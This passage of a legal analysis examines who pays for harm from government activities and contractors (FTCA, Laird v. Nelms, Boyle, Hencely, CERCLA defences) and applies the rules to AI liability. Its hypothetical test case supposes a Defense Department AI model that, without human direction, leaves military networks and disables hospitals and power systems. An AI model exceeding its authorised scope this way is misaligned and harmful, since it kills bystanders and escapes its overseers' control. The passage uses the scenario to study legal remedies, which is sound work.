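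For a long time, most people injured by a careless federal employee could only ask Congress for a private bill, a statute that paid one named claimant. Members introduced 1,829 such bills in the Congress of 1941–42 and approved 593, for a total of about $1 million, according to figures the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 replaced much of this system. It allows claims for harm caused by the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a federal employee at work, if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act occurred. The Act lists exceptions and bars punitive damages.

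### The Texas City explosion

After the Second World War the United States had to help feed Germany, Japan and Korea, so it reopened munitions plants to make fertiliser from ammonium nitrate, which is also an ingredient of explosives. Private firms ran the plants under Army supervision and to detailed federal specifications. On the morning of 16 April 1947, somebody noticed smoke in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French ship loading the fertiliser at Texas City, Texas. The ship exploded about an hour later, and a second ship, the *High Flyer*, exploded early the next day. More than 560 people died and some 3,000 were injured.

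Victims brought about 300 suits claiming a total of $200 million, and the courts tried the claim over Henry Dalehite's death first. The trial judge found the government negligent and awarded $75,000. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 4–3. It dismissed the negligence case under an exception in the Act, discussed below, and dealt with strict liability in two paragraphs.

Justice Stanley Reed reasoned that strict liability applies however the defendant behaved, whereas the Act requires a negligent or wrongful act. The victims argued that "wrongful" had to cover something beyond negligence. Reed agreed but thought Congress meant trespasses that were not strictly negligent. The word still required some kind of misconduct, so the United States had not agreed to be sued merely for engaging in a dangerous activity. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, argued that the government had been negligent,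 and did not challenge this part of the decision.

### A sonic boom in North Carolina

Not all lower courts treated Reed's two paragraphs as final. In *Nelms v. Laird* (1971), a North Carolina homeowner sought $16,000 for damage he blamed on sonic booms. The Air Force conceded that one of its planes had caused a boom near his home on the day of the main damage, but denied that the boom had harmed the house. Nelms could not prove that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly, but the Fourth Circuit allowed him to sue in strict liability because North Carolina would have held a private person liable on that basis.

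The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Justice William Rehnquist held that the phrase "negligent or wrongful act or omission" sets a single federal limit on the acts for which the government can be sued, whatever state law says about private defendants. Strict liability does not require negligence or wrongdoing, so the Act excludes it in every state. Nelms could not avoid this limit by calling the pressure wave a trespass.

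Rehnquist also relied on a House committee memorandum from 1942. According to the memorandum, Congress did not want to authorise suits over a lawful project, such as flood control, merely because a private person would have been liable, when no official had done anything wrong. Congress had also voted compensation for the Texas City victims in 1955 without changing the Court's interpretation of the Act.

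Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought "negligent or wrongful" covered everything that state law treats as a tort. An earlier Senate bill had covered only negligence, and a House committee had widened the wording to include acts that were wrongful but not negligent. The committees that recommended the final Act wrote that it would allow any tort claim outside its listed exceptions, which did not include strict liability. Stewart gave the example of blasting for a new road. A private builder must usually pay for the damage even if it was careful, but after *Laird* the neighbours get nothing if federal employees set off the same charge with the same care.

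The 1942 memorandum weakens Stewart's argument. He pointed out that it concerned a different provision, but whoever wrote it evidently did not expect the government to pay where nobody was at fault. The result in *Laird* is still difficult to defend as policy. The Iowa judges in the propane case made a railway pay because it could spread the cost among its customers, and the federal government can spread a loss among all taxpayers. Congress could overturn *Laird* by adding a few words to the Act.

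### The discretionary function exception

Victims who can prove carelessness may still lose, because the Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused that discretion. This exclusion is meant to stop judges from using damages claims to second-guess political, social and economic decisions.

The Texas City victims lost their negligence claim because of this exception. The plants bagged the fertiliser at about 200°F, and after a fire in a railway wagon the rail industry's Bureau of Explosives suggested lowering the temperature. The commanding officers of two plants advised against it because cooling the product would raise costs or reduce output. The majority treated such decisions as protected planning. Jackson, dissenting, wrote that the old maxim that the King can do no wrong now read, "The King can do only little wrongs." He rejected immunity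 for "every balancing of care against cost" by officials at every level.

The Supreme Court later set out a two-part test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court first asks whether the government employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy specifically prescribed what to do, there was no discretion to protect and the claim can proceed. The claim in *Berkovitz* could proceed because the family of a baby who had contracted polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving safety data that the regulations required. If the employee did have a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy.

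*United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which concerned federal supervision of a struggling savings institution, made the second part harder for claimants. It held that day-to-day management decisions can qualify, not only high-level planning. If the rules leave a choice to an employee, courts presume that it rests on policy. The employee need not have considered policy, as long as policy could have influenced the choice. The Court contrasted this with an official driving a car on government business. The driver's choices have nothing to do with policy, so the victim of a collision can sue.

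Some negligence claims therefore succeed. In *Indian Towing* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a suit over the Coast Guard's careless operation of a lighthouse. But the exception may discourage agencies from writing precise safety rules, because victims have a claim when an agency breaks a precise rule, but usually not when it breaches a vague duty to protect the public.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

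Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, blaming the fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge heard 24 claims as samples and held the government liable in nine. He found that officials had monitored radiation inadequately in the towns downwind and had not told residents enough about the danger. He also found that they had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

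In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards. Congress had told the commission to protect health but had left it to decide how, and nobody could identify a specific procedure that the test staff had ignored. The court read the victims' case as a complaint that the government could have planned better. It called this "probably correct" but not enough, because the exception applies whether or not the planners were negligent. The decision came a year before *Berkovitz*, but the two-part test would probably have led to the same result.

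Judge Monroe McKay agreed that precedent required this outcome but called the Act largely a false promise outside "fender benders" and perhaps some medical malpractice. The trial judge had found that the safety plans departed from the best scientific knowledge and that the failures had caused cancer deaths. Those findings would have been enough to hold a private company liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, according to *Roberts v. United States* (D. Nev. 1989).

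Workers at the same site had more success. About 220 of them sued over the government's alleged failure to protect them from radiation. The Ninth Circuit refused to end the case at an early stage because the government had to prove that the exception applied and had not done so.

Unlike victims of a serious accident at a licensed nuclear plant, the victims in *Allen* could not rely on a waiver of defences and had to seek compensation from Congress.

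### What Congress paid instead

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, 28 years after the last of the Nevada tests covered by *Allen*. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, a guide for claimants, describes the Act as partial restitution and a non-adversarial alternative to litigation. Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. A "downwinder" qualifies by showing, for example, that they spent a year in a listed area during the testing period and were later diagnosed with a listed cancer.

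This removes the hardest part of a radiation claim, because doctors usually cannot tell whether fallout caused a particular patient's cancer. Some recipients would have fallen ill anyway. In exchange, the payments are fixed regardless of each victim's losses. Before 2025 they reached $50,000 for downwinders and $75,000 for people who took part in the tests, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*.

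The programme stopped accepting new claims in June 2024, and Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025. Downwinders, test participants and qualifying uranium workers can now each receive $100,000, though test participants must deduct what they received from the Department of Veterans Affairs for the same illness. The affected areas now include all of Idaho, New Mexico and Utah.

The 2025 law also covers people who lived, worked or studied in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They receive $50,000 or their unreimbursed medical costs, whichever is greater. If the person has died, a surviving spouse receives $25,000. Multiple myeloma is on the list of illnesses, so the sisters in the St. Louis case may be eligible if they lived in one of the listed postcodes for long enough.

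On 17 November the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to newly eligible claimants had passed $1 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports more than 67,000 claims and 14,000 approvals since July 2025. Going by Legis1's figures for 24 August 2026, the total since 1990 appears to be over $3.3 billion on 51,994 approved claims.

Claimants must file by the end of 2027. Stone (2025) criticises this deadline because it leaves families depending on Congress to renew the programme, as they did when it lapsed in 2024. Victims with a legal claim against a private company do not depend on Congress in this way.

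### State governments

States also have sovereign immunity, and each decides how much to give up. Congress can remove it for some claims involving constitutional rights, as Open Casebook's *Duty III* notes, but an ordinary accident claim depends on state law. Washington State accepts liability for its "tortious conduct" to the same extent as a private person, which leaves more room for strict liability than the federal wording does. In California, a public body is liable only where a statute provides for it. Texas allows only certain kinds of claim and limits the state's liability for deaths and injuries to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident. If a Texas state agency caused the 120 deaths in the test case and the families had a valid claim, they would share at most $500,000, or about $4,200 for each person who died.

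### Federal AI projects

The question of who would pay already matters for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform using the national laboratories' supercomputers, and to use it to train scientific models and develop AI agents. These models may be much narrower than the general-purpose model in the test case, but an agent that runs experiments or controls equipment could still hurt people outside the laboratory.

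Agencies also use AI systems that private companies developed. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, with exemptions for national security systems. Under *Berkovitz*, the discretionary function exception would not protect the government if an official skipped a specific mandatory test. But the memorandum also let agencies waive its requirements in some circumstances, and the government would argue that granting a waiver was a policy choice that the exception protects. It would make the same argument about how much testing was enough if the rules left that open.

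### The test case

Suppose a federal agency trains the model in the test case and runs it with its own staff, and the same accident happens. *Laird* bars the strict liability claim even if the state treats the activity as abnormally dangerous. The families cannot prove carelessness, so they recover nothing in court. A private developer that had taken the same precautions would owe them full damages.

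Even if the judge inferred carelessness from the malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes, the families would still face the discretionary function exception. The government would argue that its choice of training methods, safeguards and release date balanced safety against cost and national need, like the decisions about the Nevada tests. The families' best response would be to look for a specific rule that the staff had broken. If nobody could establish which decision led to the accident, the outcome might depend on who had to prove that the exception applied, and the Ninth Circuit's approach to that question would help the families.

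Congress might compensate the victims later. If it copied the payments to downwinders, the families of the dead would receive $12 million between them, and the owners of damaged property would receive nothing. Not having to prove causation would also help these families less than it helps cancer patients, because the families already know that the model caused the deaths.

People harmed by a military model could have even less recourse. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims from combat operations in wartime, so victims of an accident abroad could not sue under it even if they proved that an American official had been careless.

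The position is different if the model belongs to a national laboratory, because private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories. The Act does not treat a contractor as a federal agency, so the government is not ordinarily liable for the carelessness of the contractor's staff. The families could try to sue the contractor under state law, including in strict liability. Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) summarises a decision that allowed state-law claims against both the government and two contractors over radioactive contamination near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. The families' compensation could therefore depend on whether the model's operators worked for the Energy Department or for a contractor.

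## Private contractors working for the government

Private companies build American weapons, run federal laboratories and provide services on military bases. The people they injure can usually sue them under state law, but contractors have two special defences. *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) protects a contractor that did what the government validly authorised and directed it to do. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) created the government contractor defence, which protects a manufacturer when the government approved the design that caused the harm. The Hanford companies tried to use this defence. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 made both defences less useful.

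### Work the government ordered

The contractor in *Yearsley* built dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation. The dikes turned the current towards the Nebraska bank, where it washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The contractor's steamboats had also churned the water with their paddle wheels, but the evidence suggested that this only sped up erosion that would have happened anyway. The government had authorised and directed all the work. Chief Justice Hughes held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's will if Congress had the power to authorise the project, but can be liable if it exceeds its authority.

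Hughes relied partly on the owners' remedy against the government. If the erosion was a taking of private property, the Constitution required compensation, which the owners could sue for in the Court of Claims. But he did not decide whether it was a taking, and the government argued that it was not, so the owners might still have recovered nothing.

Contractors often call this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", as if they shared the government's own immunity. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, made that argument when detainees sued over its work rules. The rules required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused could spend up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The trial judge found that the government's contract did not require GEO to adopt these rules and ordered a trial, but GEO wanted to appeal first.

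In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a contractor whose *Yearsley* defence is rejected before trial must go through the trial before it can appeal. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only because it acted lawfully, so it is a defence to liability and not an immunity from trial. All nine justices agreed on the result, although Justice Samuel Alito would have asked whether delaying the appeal endangered an important public interest. The ruling probably strengthens claimants' position in settlement talks.

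Strict liability fits awkwardly with this reasoning because it applies even to lawful and careful conduct. A contractor could argue that it did nothing wrong because it obeyed valid instructions. Its victims could reply that the government authorised the activity but not the accident. The erosion in *Yearsley* was the expected result of the dikes, so the case gives little guidance about accidents.

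### Designs the government approved

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law could displace such a claim, and asked the appeal court to clarify whether it had applied the correct test to the evidence.

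No statute protected Sikorsky. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned from the discretionary function exception, which covers the government's choice of a military design because officials must judge, for example, how much safety to give up for effectiveness in combat. If victims could sue the manufacturer instead, it would raise its prices, and the government would end up paying for the decision anyway. Scalia therefore barred state-law liability for design defects in military equipment when:

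- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The specification requirements are meant to ensure that a government officer considered the disputed feature. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have an incentive to hide risks, because it might lose the contract by disclosing them.

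Scalia gave two examples of purchases that the defence would not cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires without breaking the contract. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open.

Boyle's father proposed a stricter rule, under which a contractor that had taken more than a minimal part in the design would lose the defence unless it had warned the government of the risks and told it about alternatives. Scalia rejected this because officials can make a real policy judgement about a design someone else drew up, and because he did not want to discourage contractors from helping with design. His ruling is useful to AI developers, since a government department would probably need a developer's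 help to specify a frontier model.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also pointed out that contractors had lobbied Congress for a defence for years without success. Scalia's argument is strongest when officials understood the risk and accepted it. But his test does not require this, because a supplier has no duty to warn officials of a defect it has missed.

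### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016 a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb, wearing a suicide vest, walked towards a race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked at the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it had also required Fluor to escort him whenever he left his work site. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb, and that he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

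Sovereign immunity prevented Hencely from suing the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him, holding that federal law displaces claims arising from a contractor's part in wartime combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the claimant complains about. The Army had told Fluor to supervise Nayeb, so a state-law duty to supervise him did not conflict with federal policy. Thomas added that *Boyle* concerned buying equipment, while Fluor was providing services. Hencely's claim can now go ahead, but he still has to prove it.

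Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base. Lawyers might then cross-examine commanders about wartime decisions and demand sensitive documents. This is a serious problem that would also arise in a trial about a military AI system. But protecting a contractor that ignored the Army's own safety rules would be an odd way to deal with it.

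Contractors will now need to show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy, according to a comment in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. *Boyle* is still good law, but Thomas relied on a principle that Brennan quoted against it in 1988, that federal law displaces state law only where the Constitution or a statute provides a basis.

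*Hencely* also makes it harder to extend *Boyle* to abnormally dangerous activities. Strict liability requires a company to pay for harm, not to change its design, so the company can follow its contract and state law at once. Scalia's argument that the government would pay through higher prices still applies. But Thomas noted that states can generally tax and regulate federal contractors like any other company, even when this indirectly burdens the government. A court could treat strict liability as another such burden.

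### Who pays when the contractor is not protected

A contractor without a defence bears the loss itself unless someone has agreed to cover it. The Agent Orange manufacturers bore such a loss after settling with veterans. According to LexPlug's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*, nine manufacturers settled the class action for $180 million. Hercules contributed more than $18 million and Wm. T. Thompson more than $3 million, and together the two companies spent over $9 million defending themselves.

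Both companies had worked under fixed-price contracts that specified the herbicide's formula. Besides relying on the Defense Production Act, they argued that the government had implicitly promised that its formula would not expose them to such claims, or had implicitly agreed to reimburse them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both implied-contract arguments in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). A dissenting judge in the appeal court, in *Hercules Incorporated v. The United States*, observed that the Supreme Court had decided *Boyle* about four years after the settlement. The manufacturers had therefore settled without knowing what defence *Boyle* would give them.

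Congress treated the companies that helped to test atomic weapons more generously. Under the *Atomic Energy Testing Liability Act*, a person injured by radiation because of a contractor's conduct in the testing programme can sue only the United States. Congress first passed such a law in 1984 and replaced it in 1990 (U.S. Code 2010). The law protects the contractors completely, but victims who could have sued them in strict liability cannot sue the United States on that basis. Victims also face the discretionary function exception, which defeated the claims over the Nevada fallout. Thomas cited this law in *Hencely* as an example of Congress protecting contractors when it wants to.

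The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product under the Act. Designation caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance that the department sets and rules out punitive damages. The department can also certify the product if it reviews the design and concludes that the product is safe, works as intended and conforms to the seller's specifications. If the seller of a certified product is sued, the court presumes that the government contractor defence applies. Claimants can rebut this presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave the department information.

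Certification is much easier to use than *Boyle*. The seller can use its own specifications, and the protection covers sales to private customers, so a general-purpose AI product could qualify. But the Act covers only claims arising from an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be terrorism. If terrorists attacked the power grid and a certified AI security system failed to stop them, its developer could rely on the Act. The Act would be difficult to apply to a model that caused a similar disaster by malfunctioning.

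### The test case

Suppose the Defense Department buys the model in the test case, and its staff use it to protect military computer networks. Without human direction, the model goes beyond those networks and disables the hospitals and power systems, causing the same deaths and damage. The families sue the developer. Suppose also the court is willing to apply *Boyle* to strict liability. The defence can cover claims by civilians as well as soldiers, but the developer must meet all three conditions.

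A general-purpose model would probably fail the condition about specifications. The developer designed it for all its customers, so the department's purchase resembles the order for stock helicopters. The contract might specify what the model must be able to do, but probably not how to train it, just as the air conditioner contract specified only the cooling capacity. The federal agency's evaluation would not change this, because testing a finished model is different from approving its design.

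The developer would have a better argument if it had fine-tuned the model for the department, that is, trained it further to change its behaviour. The department might have approved the training examples, or asked the developer to remove a safeguard that required human approval for actions outside the network, and an official would then have considered the feature in dispute. But if the tendency to attack other systems came from the original training, the department's approval of the later changes would not help the developer. It could be very hard to find out whether the original training or the later changes were responsible, since engineers do not specify a model's behaviour in advance as they do the design of a hatch.

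Whether the model conformed to the specifications would also depend on their wording. If they required the model to stay inside military networks, it did not conform. If they did not mention outside systems, they were probably not precise enough. The defence would be strongest if the department had asked for the dangerous feature and got it, for example by ordering the developer to remove the human approval step.

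Whether the developer met the condition about warnings would depend on its own tests. If the model had attacked outside systems in some tests and the developer had not told the department, the developer would lose the defence. A developer that had never run such tests would have nothing to disclose. Scalia wanted to stop suppliers from gaining by concealing dangers, but his rule covers only dangers they know about, so it may reward a developer for testing less. Compulsory testing would reduce this problem. If the agency's evaluation had already revealed the behaviour, the developer could argue that the government knew, even if the officials who bought the model did not.

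If the developer's staff had operated the model for the department, the developer might also rely on *Yearsley*. It would have to show that the government had authorised what the model did, and an instruction to protect military networks does not cover disabling hospitals. After *GEO Group*, if the court rejected this defence, the developer could not appeal that ruling until after a trial.

If the developer's *Boyle* defence succeeded, the families could sue only the government, and *Laird* would bar their strict liability claim. They would probably recover nothing. If the defence failed, the developer would owe the full amount, and after *Hercules* it could not expect the department to reimburse it without an agreement. A 1958 statute lets the Defense Department agree to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Such an agreement could also help the families, because the developer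 might not have enough money to pay them.

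## A closed list of defences: the Superfund statute

Judges created most of the defences described so far, often because no legislature had decided whether official involvement should excuse a defendant. A legislature that creates strict liability can settle the question in advance by listing the only defences it allows.

Congress set a closed list of defences in the *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980* (CERCLA, or the Superfund statute), which deals with chemical spills and old waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site with money from a public fund, the Superfund, and then sue the people responsible to get the money back. States and private parties can also sue to recover their cleanup costs.

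### Who pays, and for what

Section 107(a), codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, applies when a hazardous substance escapes from a site, or threatens to, and somebody spends money dealing with it. Four groups are liable:

- the site's current owner and operator
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste arrived
- anyone who arranged for their waste to go there, whom lawyers call "arrangers"
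- transporters who chose the site

Liable parties must pay for the cleanup, for some health studies and for damage to natural resources such as rivers and fish. People made ill by the waste cannot recover for their illness under section 107 and have to sue under state law instead.

The four groups are liable "subject only to the defenses" in section 107(b), regardless of any other rule of law. Section 107 does not state that their liability is strict, but in *State of New York v. Shore Realty Corp* (1985), the Second Circuit explained why it is. Congress had passed a last-minute compromise bill that left out an explicit strict liability provision but defined liability by reference to the Clean Water Act's rules on spills, which courts had already interpreted as strict. The bill's sponsors had also told Congress that liability would be strict.

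Donald LeoGrande set up Shore Realty in 1983 to buy a small peninsula on Long Island for condominiums. Tenants were illegally storing hazardous chemicals there in corroding tanks. LeoGrande's own consultant warned that the site could become a "potential time bomb" and estimated that cleanup and monitoring would cost between $650,000 and more than $1 million. New York refused to waive Shore's liability, but Shore bought the site anyway. The tenants added nearly 90,000 gallons of chemicals before Shore evicted them, and they left about 700,000 gallons behind.

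When the state sued for what it had spent on the site, Shore Realty replied that it had not put the chemicals there. The Second Circuit held that a current owner is liable whether or not it caused the release. The court noted that Congress had dropped language from an early House bill that limited liability to people who "caused or contributed to" a release. The judges also reasoned that every defence in section 107(b) concerns causation, so the list would be pointless if the state had to prove causation. They also worried that owners would otherwise stop dumping and sell their sites to buyers who would not be liable.

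### The three listed causes

To escape liability under section 107(b), a defendant must prove that an act of God, an act of war, an unrelated third party or some combination of these was the sole cause of the release and the resulting damage. The U.S. Code has nearly the same list of defences for oil spills.

An act of God is a natural disaster so exceptional that nobody could have prevented its effects by care or foresight. The legal guide *Defenses and Exceptions to Liability* reports that defendants have had little success with this defence, and that courts read all three defences narrowly. Proof of due care is not enough by itself to avoid liability, but it may reduce a defendant's share when a court divides the costs among several polluters.

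The third-party defence has the most conditions. The defendant must prove that it took due care with the substance and guarded against the third party's foreseeable acts. It cannot blame its own employees or agents, or anyone whose conduct was connected with a contract they had with the defendant. The contract rule has one exception, for cargo that a railway accepts on its published terms, so a company that sends chemicals by rail can still blame the railway.

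Shore Realty could not use this defence because it knew what its tenants were doing and could have foreseen that they would carry on. The defence succeeded in *New York v. Lashins Arcade Co* (1996), where the same court held that the current owner of a shopping centre did not have to pay for investigating and cleaning up contaminated groundwater.

The first important dispute about the act-of-war defence concerned fuel for American military aircraft in the Second World War. Oil companies near Los Angeles used sulphuric acid to make the fuel, and by late 1944 they had more spent acid than they could reuse or reprocess. They dumped acid and acid sludge in pits at Fullerton, California, on a site owned by a contractor named Eli McColl. The government knew that making more fuel would produce more acid waste, and it twice refused materials for new reprocessing plants in northern California. In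 the 1990s the government cleaned up the site for close to $100 million.

Nothing in section 107(b) protects a company because the government wanted its product. In *United States of America v. Shell Oil Company* (2002), the oil companies therefore argued that the government's control of wartime fuel production was an act of war. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that the phrase seemed to come from international law, where it refers to force or similar action by one state against another, and that older cases had distinguished acts of war from contracts. The companies had also sought these contracts and profited from them. Even if the government's control had been an act of war, it was not the sole cause of the pollution. Nobody had ordered the companies to dump the acid, they had other ways to dispose of it, and much of the waste came from making other products.

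Gibbons Law Alert reports that the act-of-war defence first succeeded in a case about dust from the World Trade Center. The developer Cedar & Washington was converting a nearby office building into a hotel when officials told it the building might contain asbestos, lead and mercury from the collapsed towers. It paid for the removal, then sued the towers' owner and tenants, as well as the airlines whose planes had hit the towers.

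In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the attacks were an act of war under CERCLA, even though no state had carried them out. The President and Congress had treated them as war, and the attackers had taken all control of the planes and buildings from the defendants. The court declined to decide whether any other terrorist attack would qualify.

Cedar & Washington argued that the dust would have been less harmful if the defendants had acted differently beforehand. If so, the attacks were not literally the only cause of the contamination. The judges thought it was enough that the attacks "overwhelmed all other causes". They compared the attacks to a tornado that scatters a building whose owner had never removed the asbestos, and thought it would be absurd to make that owner pay. The test is still demanding, because an outside event that merely triggers a release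 does not overwhelm the defendant's own contribution.

### When the government is the polluter

The oil companies also claimed that the United States should pay for the McColl site. Section 120 makes federal agencies liable under CERCLA "in the same manner and to the same extent" as private bodies. The government argued that this applied only when it acted like a private body, but the Ninth Circuit pointed out that the government had repeatedly been made to pay for cleaning up military bases. Someone who cleans up after a federal agency can therefore bring the kind of strict liability claim that *Laird* denied to a man who alleged that a sonic boom had damaged his house.

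The government is liable only if it belongs to one of the four groups. The judges held that it was not an arranger for most of the McColl waste, because it had never owned the waste or controlled its disposal, and buying the fuel did not make it an arranger. It conceded that it was an arranger for the 5.5% or so of the waste that came from treating benzol it owned, and it had to pay the whole cost of cleaning up that share.

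The oil companies did better under their wartime contracts, in which the government promised to cover certain new taxes and charges. The Federal Circuit held that this promise included CERCLA costs, in an opinion reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (2014). It later upheld an award of $99.5 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Government Liable for $99 Million in Breach of Contract Damages* (2018). The makers of Agent Orange asked the courts to infer such a promise and received nothing.

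Under CERCLA, a polluter cannot transfer its liability by contract, but it can arrange for somebody else to reimburse it. The McColl litigation continued for years after the award, and Morgan Lewis' *Oil Companies Must Pay Nearly $50M to United States* (2020) describes a later ruling against the companies.

### Releases within a permit

Section 107(b) does not mention compliance with regulations, but a separate provision deals with pollution that a permit allows. Section 101(10) defines eleven kinds of "federally permitted release", including certain discharges into rivers, releases from licensed hazardous waste facilities and releases of nuclear material under a licence.

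EPA's *Scope of federally permitted release exemption* describes federally permitted releases as exempt from CERCLA liability. That is correct but could mislead, because the polluter may still have to pay under other law. Under section 107(j), anyone who wants to recover the cost of cleaning up such a release must rely on "existing law in lieu of this section". All other federal and state law, including the common law, continues to apply.

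Suppose a factory has a Clean Water Act permit to discharge up to 100 pounds of a chemical into a river each day. One day it discharges 130 pounds, and a town spends $1.3 million removing the chemical. For the factory to use section 107(j), the discharge must first fit one of the statute's definitions of a "federally permitted release". The main definition for discharges into rivers requires the discharge to be "in compliance with" the permit. Section 107(j) does not specify who must prove this. A party relying on a statutory exception usually must prove that it applies, so the factory would probably need to produce its permit and discharge records.

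The extra 30 pounds exceeded the permit, so the factory is strictly liable under CERCLA for the cost of removing them. The other 100 pounds fall outside section 107 if the court treats them separately. If the cleanup cost is proportional to the quantity, the town can recover $300,000 under CERCLA and must seek the remaining $1 million under other law. But the factory would have to persuade the court to divide the bill. If the town had to dredge the same stretch of river regardless of the amount, there may be no sensible way to divide it, and the factory could owe all $1.3 million under CERCLA. A court might also decide that the whole day's discharge violated the permit.

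The town's claim for the permitted 100 pounds could be as strong as its CERCLA claim or much weaker, depending on the state. New York public nuisance law, for example, does not require proof of fault, and the Second Circuit relied on it to order Shore Realty to clean up its site. Where state law requires negligence, the town would have to prove that discharging an amount the permit allowed was careless.

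The answer may be different if the factory releases the chemical into the air. Most of the definitions require compliance, but Congress exempted air emissions that are "subject to" certain Clean Air Act permits and rules. The law firm Williams Mullen explains that the EPA long read "subject to" as requiring compliance, because otherwise nearly all air emissions would be exempt, including dangerous ones. The EPA adopted this view in guidance it published in 2002. Under that guidance, releases from accidents and malfunctions would usually not qualify as federally permitted.

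Courts considered this interpretation after a fire at a steel mill. For months after the fire, U.S. Steel's plants released air pollution with elevated levels of benzene and other hazardous substances. The trial court rejected the EPA's reading, as Arnold & Porter's *Air Emissions Ruling Undermines EPA Guidance On CERCLA* (2020) describes. In 2021, the Third Circuit agreed with the trial court that emissions are "subject to" a permit if the permit governs them, even if the polluter has broken it (summarised in Mitchell Williams, 2021). The dispute was about a duty to report releases, but the same definition applies to liability. On the courts' reading, all 130 pounds would fall outside section 107 if the factory's air permit covered the chemical.

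### Other provisions about approval and compliance

Section 107(i) bars anyone from using CERCLA to recover the cost of cleaning up after the application of a federally registered pesticide. As with permitted releases, claims under other laws survive, so the Langans, whose organic vegetables were contaminated by a neighbour's spraying, could still win under Washington law.

Section 107(f) contains a narrower exemption for damage to natural resources. A company does not owe these damages if an environmental impact statement, or a similar study, specifically identified the loss as irreversible, the permit authorised that loss, and the company kept to the permit. A general permission to operate is not enough, because an official must have considered and accepted the particular harm.

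Compliance also affects how much a polluter may owe. For most facilities, CERCLA caps liability at the cost of the cleanup plus $50 million in damages. A company loses the cap if the main cause of the release was a breach of safety or operating rules that it knew about. It also loses the cap for wilful misconduct or for refusing to cooperate with officials during the cleanup.

Congress once planned a much larger reward for compliance at hazardous waste facilities. An owner that followed the rules, closed its site properly and monitored it for up to five years could have transferred its liability to a public fund, which would then have paid claimants. Congress repealed the fund in 1986.

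Congress is unlikely to have left compliance off the list of defences by oversight, since the same section contains so many provisions about permits and rules. It decided the effect of compliance separately for each setting, and nowhere made compliance a complete defence to every claim.

### Choices for an AI statute

A legislature that wants a closed list of defences for AI developers needs wording like CERCLA's "subject only to". Without it, developers could argue that judges may still add common-law defences, such as the public-duty exception. Stating that compliance is no defence would be safer than relying on its omission from the list.

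The legislature would also have to decide which causes belong on the list. Natural disasters will rarely matter. For an act-of-war defence, the legislature would need to specify whether cyberattacks by foreign governments and terrorist groups count, because the September 11 decision leaves this very uncertain.

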